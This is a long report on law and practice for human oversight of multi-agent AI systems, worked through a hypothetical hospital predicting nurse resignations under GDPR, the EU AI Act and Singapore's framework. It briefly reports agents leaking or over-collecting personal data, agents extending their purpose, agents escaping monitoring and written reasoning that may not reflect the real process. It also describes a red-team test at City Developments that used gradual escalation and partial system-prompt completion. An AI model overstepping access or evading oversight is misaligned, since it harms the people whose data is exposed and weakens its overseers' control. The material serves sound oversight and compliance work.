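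Microsoft told The Stack that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that the company had corrected the configuration worldwide. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* notes that Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations the fault affected.

People had made their decision when they labelled the emails and wrote the policy, and then relied on software to apply it. A user who received a summary of their own draft would have seen nothing unusual. Even the specialist who covered the fault for Office365ITPros did not notice that it had affected their own organisation until a reader pointed it out.

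The same article describes a simple test, which involves sending a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asking Copilot about the project. When the test was run, Microsoft had already fixed the fault, and Copilot refused to disclose the contents. Running the test regularly on sent emails would have exposed the fault.

The hospital could add an invented nurse with an invented illness to a test copy of the sickness file and run the agents on it after every software update. If the illness appeared in a message, shared memory or the log, an access limit would have failed.

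### Failures that nobody reports

Public incidents are a poor guide to which errors are common. An academic could expose Deloitte's false references because anyone can look up a book, but outsiders cannot check a hospital's payroll. The Meta incident became public because a journalist saw internal documents. People might never recognise a wrong turnover rate as an incident, even if it leads to a badly spent budget.

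Incident databases don't remove this bias. The AI Incident Database's entry for Meta relies on The Verge's article, which credits The Information. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of news coverage. It refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", although the spokesperson said only that the agent was similar to OpenClaw, an open-source product. Several entries can therefore repeat one account without confirming it.

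Successful checks are even harder to count. Deloitte's reviewers corrected some errors before the report went out, but Deloitte didn't say in its letter how many, so nobody outside the firm can work out what share they caught. The hospital could avoid this problem by recording every correction, the checkpoint where it happened, and any error found later.

It could also estimate how many errors nobody has found by having two people check the same reports separately. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second person found half of the first person's errors (6 of 12), so they may have found about half of all the errors. The estimated total is then

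12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the two reviewers found 16 different errors, which leaves an estimated 4 undetected. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. If neither knows what "end of post" means, both will miss the 90 nurses and the estimate will be too low.

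## Data protection law and meaningful human involvement

The employers in the ICO's recruitment inquiry thought their managers were making the decisions, but the ICO thought software was making many of them. The difference matters legally because people have extra rights when a decision about them is automated. In the EU, these rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU, and the two now differ on automated decisions.

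Suppose the hospital's agents produce two outputs from the same records, with very different legal positions. The first is a finding that wards with many night shifts lose nurses at twice the usual rate. The second is a list of 200 named nurses, each with a probability of resigning within a year.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. To base the decision on special category data, such as sickness records, the organisation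 needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law.

The hospital might reply that its agents decide nothing and only supply a number. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. An applicant who was refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy.

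The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. Without this ruling, SCHUFA would not have owed applicants an explanation because it had not refused the loan, and the bank could not have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

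The Court did not specify how much reliance is "strong", and the case involved two separate companies. The ruling is most directly relevant to a supplier that sells resignation scores to hospitals, since the supplier could be making automated decisions itself. A hospital that produces its own list is responsible for both the score and its use. It still cannot rely on a manager's final approval as meaningful human involvement if the manager nearly always follows the score.

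### The ward finding and the list

In the UK, the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making, defines profiling as using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The list of nurses is clearly profiling. Whether it also leads to an automated decision depends on what the hospital does with it.

| What the hospital does | Is it a significant decision about a person? | Is it solely automated? |
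| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves its retention budget to wards with many night shifts | No, it concerns wards | The question doesn't arise |
| Has a manager invite every listed nurse to discuss their hours | Probably not, because the effect is small | The question hardly matters |
| Has a manager weigh the list against appraisals before choosing whom to promote | Yes | No, if the manager really weighs the evidence |
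| Has a manager choose whom to promote, but the manager almost never picks a listed nurse | Yes | Possibly, if the manager relies on the list without considering each nurse |
| Has software remove listed nurses from a training programme | Yes, if the programme affects their careers | Yes |

The last four rows could all involve the same list, so nobody can settle the legal question by inspecting the agents' output. The personnel analyst may check the list thoroughly, but the manager decides on a promotion. The ICO warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily look for human involvement at the wrong point.

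The ward finding falls outside Article 22, but other data protection rules apply because the agents read thousands of personal records to produce it. The finding could also reveal personal data if it covers a group as small as the three nurses who left Ward 7. A manager could use a general finding against one person, for example by assuming that a nurse who has been absent for a long time will soon resign. The ICO points out that what is true of a large group may not be true of an individual in it.

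### What changed in the UK

Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*, replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. The ICO, quoted in the Inside Privacy article *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

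A UK organisation can make many significant decisions automatically if it tells people about them, lets them respond, offers human intervention and allows them to contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The government can change what this covers through regulations, with Parliament's approval.

The change gives the hospital only limited freedom, because stricter rules still apply to any significant decision based even partly on special category data, which includes the sickness records used for the list. To make such a decision automatically, the hospital would need each nurse's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that requires or authorises the decision. Consent is a weak basis here because a nurse may not feel free to refuse an employer.

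Leaving out the sickness file might not solve this. Payroll records can include sick pay and deductions for union subscriptions, which reveal special category data about health and union membership. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agentic AI, the ICO warns that agents may infer such information even when their task doesn't require it. An organisation should assess this risk in advance. It must then either prevent the inference with technical limits, or have a legal basis for it and tell people about it. The hospital could block the retriever from reading the pay codes for sick pay and union subscriptions.

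### What makes involvement meaningful

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance, describes what meaningful involvement requires. A person should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. The organisation should record how the person was involved.

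These conditions apply to every decision. If a manager reviews 20 of the 200 listed nurses and the software handles the other 180, those 180 decisions have no meaningful human involvement. At ten minutes per nurse, reviewing all 200 would take about 33 hours. The manager must also review each decision before the hospital acts on it. Approving the agents' plan does not count as involvement in a later decision about a nurse.

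The ICO gives an example of a review that counts as meaningful human involvement. A clocking-in system records that an employee has repeatedly been late, and a personnel manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. A reviewer can meet this legal test and still miss an error in the data. The manager controls the decision, but would issue an undeserved warning if the clock ran ten minutes fast.

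Training and authority don't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. The physicians who used CORA had relevant expertise and could reject its answers, yet they sometimes abandoned a correct answer when CORA gave a wrong one. The legal conditions make a real review possible, but an organisation has to check separately how well its reviewers catch errors.

Spot checks are useful for this second purpose. In *What else do we need to consider?* (2026), the ICO recommends manually reviewing a sample of automated decisions to find errors and bias. It also says that monitoring a system's accuracy does not count as human intervention, because nobody is making a significant decision about a particular person. The hospital would need both kinds of check, because a manager can't tell from one nurse's score whether the scores are reliable. The manager should consider each nurse before deciding on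 a promotion, and the personnel analyst should compare last year's list with the nurses who actually resigned.

This guidance is still a draft, which the ICO published on 31 March 2026 for a consultation that closed on 29 May. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the previous version will stay available until the new one is ready. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. According to the law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on the subject, which the ICO has a legal duty to develop.

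The new articles of the UK GDPR already bind the hospital, whatever happens to the draft, but the ICO could still change the details of what it expects from reviewers. It has reason to be more precise, since its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

### How much the agents should see

An organisation must have a clear purpose for using personal data. In its report on agents, the ICO warns against defining the purpose so broadly that it covers anything an agent might do. "Workforce analytics" would cover the ward finding, the list and almost anything else the hospital could do with staff records. A narrower purpose, such as "finding out why permanent nurses resigned last year", covers the finding but not the list, because predicting who will resign next is a separate purpose. Nurses who reported an illness to receive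 sick pay would hardly expect the hospital to use that information to predict resignations.

Agents might also extend the purpose themselves. The ICO warns that they could seek out new personal data or reuse data that an organisation collected for something else. For example, the hospital's planner might add predictions to help explain turnover, and request the records of nurses who haven't left. A person who compares the plan with the stated purpose could catch this before the retriever fetches anything.

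The people and organisations the ICO consulted disagreed about how much data agents should start with. Many wanted users to choose in advance which information and systems an agent may use for each purpose. Some suggested expanding access gradually, once the system has shown that it works. Others preferred to give agents more information from the start, subject to controls, because context helps them learn and perform better.

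Yan and colleagues' agents made more silent errors without their initial evidence, which is some evidence that more context helps. But the leaks in AgentLeak suggest that whatever the retriever receives may reach all five of the hospital's agents, including those that don't need it.

The ICO accepts that too little access could limit what agents can do, but it rejects giving them data just because it might be useful later. The organisation needs a justifiable reason for each agent's access. The ICO compares this with the principle of least privilege, under which each user of a computer system gets only the access their work requires.

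The UK GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary", so data minimisation must still leave enough data for the task. For example, the critic's data would be inadequate for checking the number of leavers if it left out the date of each nurse's last salary payment.

The hospital could settle such questions by running last year's turnover analysis with and without a particular field. It would have a reason to include the last payment date if that corrected the number of leavers, but no reason to let the agents read diagnoses if adding them made no difference. This test puts gradual access into practice and produces a record that the hospital can show to a regulator.

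### Responsibility, accuracy and tracing

The ICO says an organisation remains responsible for how it uses personal data, even if it can't fully control what its agents do. Agents are not legal entities, and the organisation still chooses whether to deploy them and how much risk to accept. Responsibility is harder to divide when a supplier runs some of the agents. The ICO lists this among the new risks because data protection law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from a processor, which acts on the controller's behalf.

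Organisations must also keep personal data accurate. UK law defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", which would include a record that a nurse left the hospital when she only changed wards. The ICO uses the term "cascading hallucinations" for plausible but false information that spreads through databases, tools and other agents. If the analyst saves the false leaving date in shared memory, the agents may reuse it in next month's report and in the list of likely leavers.

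The nurse has a right to have the error corrected, but the hospital would first have to find every copy of it and every score based on it. The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose AI agents assess a prospective tenant using incorrect information. If the agents draw on many sources and make their own inferences, the company may struggle to find either the original error or its effects.

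Dividing work among specialised agents could make this harder. The ICO suggests that using several agents, each trained for one task, might improve a system's accuracy, but that their tool calls and unplanned steps could obscure what data the system uses and where it makes decisions. It gives no measurements of either effect. In the comparisons at Westermo and by Kim and colleagues, multi-agent systems did better on some tasks and worse on others, so the hospital could end up with a system that is harder to trace and no more accurate. The hospital could make the system easier to trace by recording each handoff, so that a reviewer can see which agent chose "end of post".

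Someone would then have to read those records. The ICO doubts that organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively, and says they may come to rely on supervisor agents. It also suggests a separate monitoring system that reads the logs and intervenes when necessary. This could work well for precise rules, such as an alert when the retriever opens a table outside its task. But a supervisor agent can make the same mistakes as the other agents, and because it is not a person, its approval can't make an automated decision a human one. If it reads complete logs, it also receives the nurses' diagnoses.

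Some agents may escape monitoring altogether. The ICO describes employees creating agents for a single task and shutting them down soon afterwards, perhaps without the knowledge of the data protection officer, who monitors the organisation's legal compliance. If a ward manager gives a payroll spreadsheet to such an agent, none of the hospital's checkpoints will apply.

### What regulators are asking for

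The ICO ran a call for evidence from 8 October to 20 November 2026 on how organisations deal with these problems. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports 30 requests under six themes, eight of them about transparency. The ICO asked about tamper-evident logs that identify the agent behind each action, and about summaries that show what an agent did and with whose data. It also asked how logs can help organisations comply with the law when a decision has several stages, as it does at the hospital if agents score nurses and a manager later chooses whom to promote.

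The ICO plans to use the answers in its guidance and the statutory code. Until then, organisations have no detailed official standard for such logs, but their existing duties still apply. The ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO also acknowledged that policy alone can't solve many of the problems, and asked whether uncertainty about the law had delayed or stopped any deployments.

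Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, which works under the EU's GDPR, has published 71 pages of guidance on AI agents. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) warns against both irrational rejection and uncritical acceptance of agents. The threats it lists include automation bias and shifting all responsibility to the user or to human supervision. A hospital would be shifting responsibility in this way if it gave its personnel analyst forty reports a day and blamed the analyst for every error.

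The AEPD's proposed measures include criteria for human checkpoints, ways to escalate a problem, reversible actions and the "four eyes" principle, under which a second person checks the work. The AEPD also lists traceability and selective limits on logging. The hospital could combine these by logging field names without their contents. Iglesias writes in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that the AEPD also expects the controller to design and document the data flows.

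### What an impact assessment should say about reviewers

A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis of the risks that a use of personal data creates for people, and of how the organisation will reduce them. The GDPR requires one before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. One example is a systematic and extensive evaluation of people, based on automated processing, that leads to significant decisions about them. The rule doesn't require the processing to be solely automated, so the hospital can't avoid an assessment of its list by having a manager make the final decision.

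Large-scale use of special category data also requires an assessment. The ward finding would probably need one because the agents read the sickness records of nurses across the hospital group, even though the finding leads to no decision about a particular nurse. The ICO advises organisations to carry out an assessment for any automated decision-making, and notes that the assessment can help them work out whether the rules on such decisions apply.

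An assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. The ICO's draft does not specify what it should say about reviewers. But "a member of staff reviews the output" would tell a regulator very little. The ICO's conditions for meaningful involvement, together with the experiments on reviewers, suggest more useful entries for the hospital's list:

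| Question | Possible entry |
| --- | --- |
| Who decides? | The ward manager decides on each promotion, and the personnel analyst checks the list |
| When does the review take place? | Before the hospital settles the shortlist, while the manager can still add or remove anyone |
| What does the manager see? | Appraisals, the reasons for each score and its known error rate, but no diagnoses |
| What does the manager need to know? | What the score predicts, which data it uses and how it can be wrong |
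| Can the manager disagree? | Yes, without a senior manager's approval |
| How much time is there? | At least ten minutes per nurse, with a daily limit on the number of reviews |
| How will the hospital test the reviews? | By planting known errors in test cases and comparing promotion rates for listed and unlisted nurses |

When the hospital fills in these entries, it may find that its ward managers don't have 33 hours to spare. It could then drop the list and keep the ward finding, which is enough to answer its original question about why nurses are leaving.

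## The EU AI Act and Singapore's framework for AI agents

The hospital's position under the EU's AI Act depends first on what the agents are used for, whereas under data protection law it depends largely on whether a manager really weighs each nurse's case. The Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding, carries fines and covers AI of every kind, while Singapore's framework is voluntary and was written by IMDA specifically for agents. Suppose the hospital group operates in the EU and also wants to follow Singapore's advice.

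### Which analyses count as high-risk

The Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a toy, and others because their purpose is listed in Annex III. According to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing as examples. The list also includes deciding who is entitled to public benefits.

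X0PA's ranking of job applicants and a credit score like SCHUFA's would therefore be high-risk in the EU, but a draft reply to a utility company's customer would not. The finding that wards with many night shifts lose more nurses is probably not high-risk, because it evaluates wards rather than individual nurses. The list of 200 nurses likely to resign is high-risk if managers are meant to use it to decide promotions.

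The Act makes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence a decision. The exception covers narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work, improvements to finished human work, and checks for departures from past decisions. It never covers a system that profiles people, so the hospital can't use it for its list.

According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, human involvement alone doesn't change a system's classification under the European Commission's draft guidelines. A tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). A manager who properly weighs every nurse's case may take the hospital outside the rules on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR, but the system remains high-risk under the AI Act.

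The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk uses count as intended if the provider presents the system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude them. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes it. The same five agents can produce both the ward finding and the list, so a hospital that documents their purpose as "workforce analytics" may make the whole system high-risk, even if nobody asks for the list.

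### When the duties start

The duties on high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The regulation leaves the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26 unchanged, but they do not yet apply.

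The Act will apply to systems already in use before the new date only after a significant change in their design, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital group that starts using its list in November 2027 could therefore continue for years without these duties. The amendments don't define a significant change for a team of agents. It might include replacing the model behind the analyst, adding a sixth agent or giving the retriever access to sickness records.

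Little of the official guidance is settled. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte finds no formal timetable for adopting them (*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*), while the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expects a final version by the end of 2026 (*Draft high risk guidelines*). An organisation should check for a later text before it relies on the draft. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission must also issue guidelines on human oversight, logging and deployers' duties, which in May it described as still to come.

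Providers and deployers of any AI system, including one that produces only the ward finding, must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The 2026 amendments weakened this duty by removing the requirement to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The first three paragraphs of Article 14 set general requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For the list of nurses, the provider might design the software to withhold all scores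 until a reviewer has opened the evidence, and might instruct managers to read a nurse's appraisals first.

The fourth paragraph lists five things that human overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

The first is to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results. This suits faults that produce visibly unusual behaviour or results. It would not reveal the error over the 90 nurses who only changed wards, because every query ran normally. For the reviewer to notice such an error, the provider would have to show them an independent headcount, or at least the definition of a leaver.

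Second, reviewers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for decisions made by people. A provider could meet this requirement with brief training, but the evidence that awareness helps is weak. The business users in Virk and Liu's study saw a warning on every task and still missed flaws, and the physicians in the Pakistani trial showed automation bias despite having completed 20 hours of AI training.

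Third, reviewers must be able to interpret the output correctly. If the list gives a nurse a 60 per cent chance of resigning, a manager might take that as a judgement about the nurse's loyalty. A better display would show how many nurses with similar scores resigned last year. If only 30 in 100 did, the manager would know the score is far too high.

Fourth, reviewers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all. An override button is not enough if reviewers rarely check the output. In the ICO's recruitment case, the manager could open every rejected candidate's answers but hardly ever did.

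The fifth is the power to intervene or stop the system, so that it halts in a safe state. If the personnel analyst halts only the writer, the retriever can keep sending sickness records to the analyst agent. A half-finished list may also remain in shared memory, where next month's run could pick it up. A useful stop control would halt all five agents, cancel their pending tool calls and mark unfinished work as unusable.

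The last paragraph of Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result separately, but only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data. A hospital could choose to have a second person review its list, but this rule would not require it.

### Logging and the deployer's duties

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must help people recognise dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article specifies what each entry should contain only for biometric identification. It doesn't mention handoffs between agents, although a log without them would be nearly useless for finding out which agent chose "end of post".

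Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A complete log would keep the nurses' diagnoses for that long too. Recording field names, row counts and fingerprints instead of contents would probably serve the article's purposes and expose much less sensitive data, but the Commission hasn't yet issued the guidelines that could confirm this.

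The rest of Article 26 is more practical. The hospital must:

- follow the provider's instructions and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose;
- monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and report serious incidents;
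- tell affected workers and their representatives before it starts using the system, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

The duty on input data is the most likely to expose a wrong insight. If the angriest nurses skipped their exit interviews, the interviews aren't representative of those who resigned, and someone at the hospital has to consider this before the agents run. The hospital also can't leave this duty to its supplier, because the supplier has never seen the interviews.

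Public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most systems listed in Annex III. Under the 2026 amendments, they can refer to relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment instead of repeating them. The hospital could use its entries on who reviews the list, and how much time they have, in both assessments.

The amendments also make it easier to look for discrimination. To find out whether the list singles out nurses from ethnic minorities, the hospital needs data on ethnicity, which is special category data. The new Article 4a allows the hospital to use such data as an exception, if no other data would do. The hospital must protect the records, for example by replacing names with codes. It must also keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Running this check with ordinary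 statistical software would be safer than giving the ethnicity column to five agents.

### Which part is the system, and who provides it

The Act defines an AI system as one that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Both the analyst alone and the five agents together fit this definition. If each agent were a separate system, the hospital could argue that almost none of them were high-risk, for example because the retriever does a narrow procedural task and the writer only improves a finished analysis.

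It seems sensible to treat the five agents as one system because they share the purpose of predicting who will resign. The draft guidelines seem to support this reading. Management Solutions reports in a second summary that the guidelines deal with complex and agentic systems. According to the first summary, the exception doesn't cover complex configurations that materially influence a high-risk decision. Shared parts remain a problem because, if the retriever also serves the finance department, a change made for finance could alter the list of nurses. The hospital would then need to test both uses.

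The provider has many more duties than the deployer, including risk management, technical documentation and testing. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) describes the provider as generally the organisation that develops the technology or has it developed. For the hospital, there are three main possibilities:

- If it buys a finished product for predicting resignations, the seller is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.
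- If it assembles five agents from a commercial model, open-source software and its own instructions, the hospital is both.
- If it buys a general tool for analysing data and uses it to rank nurses, it changes the tool's purpose and can become the provider of a high-risk system.

A personnel analyst could accidentally trigger the third case just by typing a new question into a tool that the hospital bought for budget reports.

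The amended Article 25 gives such a hospital some help. The original provider must share documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and must allow technical access for testing. It has no such duties if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Suppliers of models and tools for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider what information and access they will give. This rule exempts suppliers that publish free, open-source components, unless those components are general-purpose models. The hospital might need separate agreements for the analyst's model, the critic's model and the charting tool.

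Independent bodies won't fill the gaps, because they currently assess only the biometric systems on the Annex III list. The provider of an employment system carries out its own assessment. The 2026 amendments mention agentic AI, but as an "emerging" technology in a list of codes that defines which systems these bodies are qualified to assess.

### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore's government announced its framework at Davos in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the digital ministry, MDDI, presents it as guidance for organisations that build or buy agents. The January text, IMDA's *MGF for Agentic AI*, already recommended both approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions and regular audits of human oversight. IMDA updated it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, adding most of the case studies as well as practices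 to counter automation bias.

IMDA says that continuous human oversight of every agent's work is "impractical at scale", so it recommends that people approve selected steps while software monitors the rest. This approach can be compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee a system but does not require them to approve each step. The findings on approval fatigue also support IMDA's recommendation.

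Singapore's framework suggests four kinds of checkpoint. People should approve high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making final decisions in healthcare, and irreversible ones, such as deleting data, sending messages or paying someone. An agent should also stop when it does something unusual, such as opening a database outside its task or picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can also set their own limits.

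IMDA advises keeping each approval request short and clear, without long logs or raw data, while stating the risk and perhaps a confidence score. Tencent's coding assistant, for example, explains a complicated command in plain language, including its side effects. But a short request can leave out a fact the reviewer needs. "Approve analysis of 300 leavers?" doesn't specify who counts as a leaver. A personnel analyst could properly answer a version that is nearly as short: "This counts everyone whose post ended, including nurses who changed wards. Approve?" The advice on confidence scores is weaker, since the single agent in the Isotopes invoice test was highly confident even when it was wrong. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that the reviewer also write down a reason before approving or rejecting.

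### Training, auditing and monitoring

IMDA recommends training reviewers to recognise common failures, such as inconsistent reasoning and reliance on outdated policies. It also warns that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Reviewers also need expertise in the subject, which may matter most because a general AI course can't teach it.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's work and how long they take. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm, since this may mean that their oversight has failed. It may also mean that the other reviewers' oversight has failed. If nine analysts each reject 1 report in 100 and a tenth rejects 15 in 100, the tenth could be the only one reading the reports. The hospital should look at the rejected reports before it speaks to the analyst.

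Software should monitor what people can't. It can raise an alert after attempted unauthorised access or repeated failed tool calls, and other agents can look for unusual behaviour. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action by default. IMDA also recommends testing agents both individually and together, and having them exchange structured messages instead of free text. These controls are good at catching an agent that breaks a rule, but the retriever broke no rule when it chose the wrong payroll field.

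The framework goes further than the AI Act on agent identity. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and the organisation should keep a central register of agents. The log should show whether an agent acted independently or for a particular user. An agent's permissions should be narrow, limited in time and no wider than those of the person who authorised it. So if a ward manager may see only Ward 7's data, the retriever shouldn't fetch Ward 8's absences for that manager, even though it can access the whole payroll. IMDA admits that current identity systems struggle when an agent serves several users with different rights or creates other agents.

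Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses its own payroll agent to show how a narrow permission can work. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a digital authorisation that lists the employee records it may use and the maximum total payment. Secure hardware blocks any action outside these limits. The hospital could issue its retriever a similar authorisation, limited to one question, two weeks and absence dates.

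### Cases that involve data work

The most useful case for the hospital is a test of access limits at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company whose agents retrieve business figures for staff. The consultancy Knovel used seven accounts with different access rights across four areas of the business. Testers held long conversations that moved gradually towards forbidden data, for instance by using a property account to ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. They compared the answers with what authorised users received. They also gave the system partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would complete them. The framework does not report how much leaked. The hospital could copy the test by logging in as a Ward 7 manager and asking indirect questions about sickness on Ward 8.

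Google and the Singapore government tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application didn't need. According to its recorded reasoning, the agent sometimes classed the details as relevant and sometimes treated everything it had received as required. The hospital's retriever could send a diagnosis to the analyst for either reason.

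At PwC Singapore, four groups share responsibility for the report-drafting agents. A named owner is accountable for the system's use and oversight, a risk team advises on controls and access, developers maintain and monitor the system, and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. Workday, which sells personnel software, gives users a factsheet listing what its recruitment agent can do and what it can't, such as make a hiring decision.

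### The list of nurses under both

The table assumes that the hospital built the agents itself, that managers will use the list for promotions, and that the AI Act's duties already apply.

| Stage | AI Act | Singapore's framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | Document and test the system, assess its effects on rights, appoint competent reviewers with authority, and inform nurses and their representatives | Assess the risks, limit each agent's data and tools, register its identity, and test the agents separately and together |
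| During | Log events automatically, monitor the system, and let reviewers override or stop it | Require approval at chosen checkpoints, raise alerts, and refuse actions when no reviewer is available |
| After | Keep the logs for at least six months, report serious incidents, tell nurses that the list played a part in a decision, and explain its role if they ask | Audit reviewers' rejections and response times, learn from errors, and protect records of failures from deletion |

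The last entry in Singapore's column could conflict with data protection law unless the hospital removes diagnoses from those records.

### Vague duties and voluntary advice

*AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) makes the main complaint about the Act's oversight rules: they require a competent person with authority, but "Nobody says who exactly the person is", or how to enforce the requirement. This is partly overstated, because Article 26 makes the deployer choose the person, and breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also covers uses as different as exam marking and border control, so it could hardly name the right job title for each.

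The vagueness about results is harder to defend, because Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that reviewers should catch and doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure that share. So the hospital could appoint a trained analyst with full authority who misses every wrong payroll field. The promised guidelines could help by treating tests with planted errors as evidence that people can oversee a system effectively.

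Singapore's framework recommends measuring reviewers, but it is voluntary, and IMDA can't fine an organisation that doesn't follow it. Its case studies describe what companies chose to do but contain few results, and none includes a count of the errors reviewers caught. In the framework's favour, IMDA revised it four months after publishing it, while the EU postponed the AI Act's main duties on high-risk systems by at least a year. An organisation can also make the framework's advice binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. PwC's division of responsibilities is a more practical answer to McClune's question about who the person is than anything in Article 26.

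### When a report triggers no checkpoint

Most of Singapore's checkpoints apply only when an agent acts on the outside world, so the list of nurses can go unchecked, like the turnover report. If the hospital adopted IMDA's examples word for word, the list could reach a manager without passing a checkpoint.

Judging risk by whether an action is reversible doesn't solve this. Dayos, another company in the framework, sorts its agents' computer support tasks by how serious an error would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agents handle the reversible, low-risk tasks, about 60 per cent of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. That makes sense for a password reset. But if the hospital deletes a list of nurses, a manager may still remember the scores, and a nurse may never learn why a promotion went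 to someone else.

IMDA's cases are better in this respect than its examples of checkpoints, because people at both Bank of Singapore and PwC review drafts, even though a draft changes nothing by itself. The framework allows organisations to add checkpoints for reviewing drafts.

The AI Act does cover the list, because its high-risk rules depend on a system's purpose, not on whether it acts. But those rules probably don't cover the ward finding if the hospital keeps it as a separate system. So there may be no specific oversight duty in the EU, and no standard checkpoint in Singapore, for the false claim that night work drives nurses out, even though that claim could redirect the whole retention budget. The Act's risk categories focus on harm to people's safety and rights, and a badly spent budget harms nurses only indirectly.

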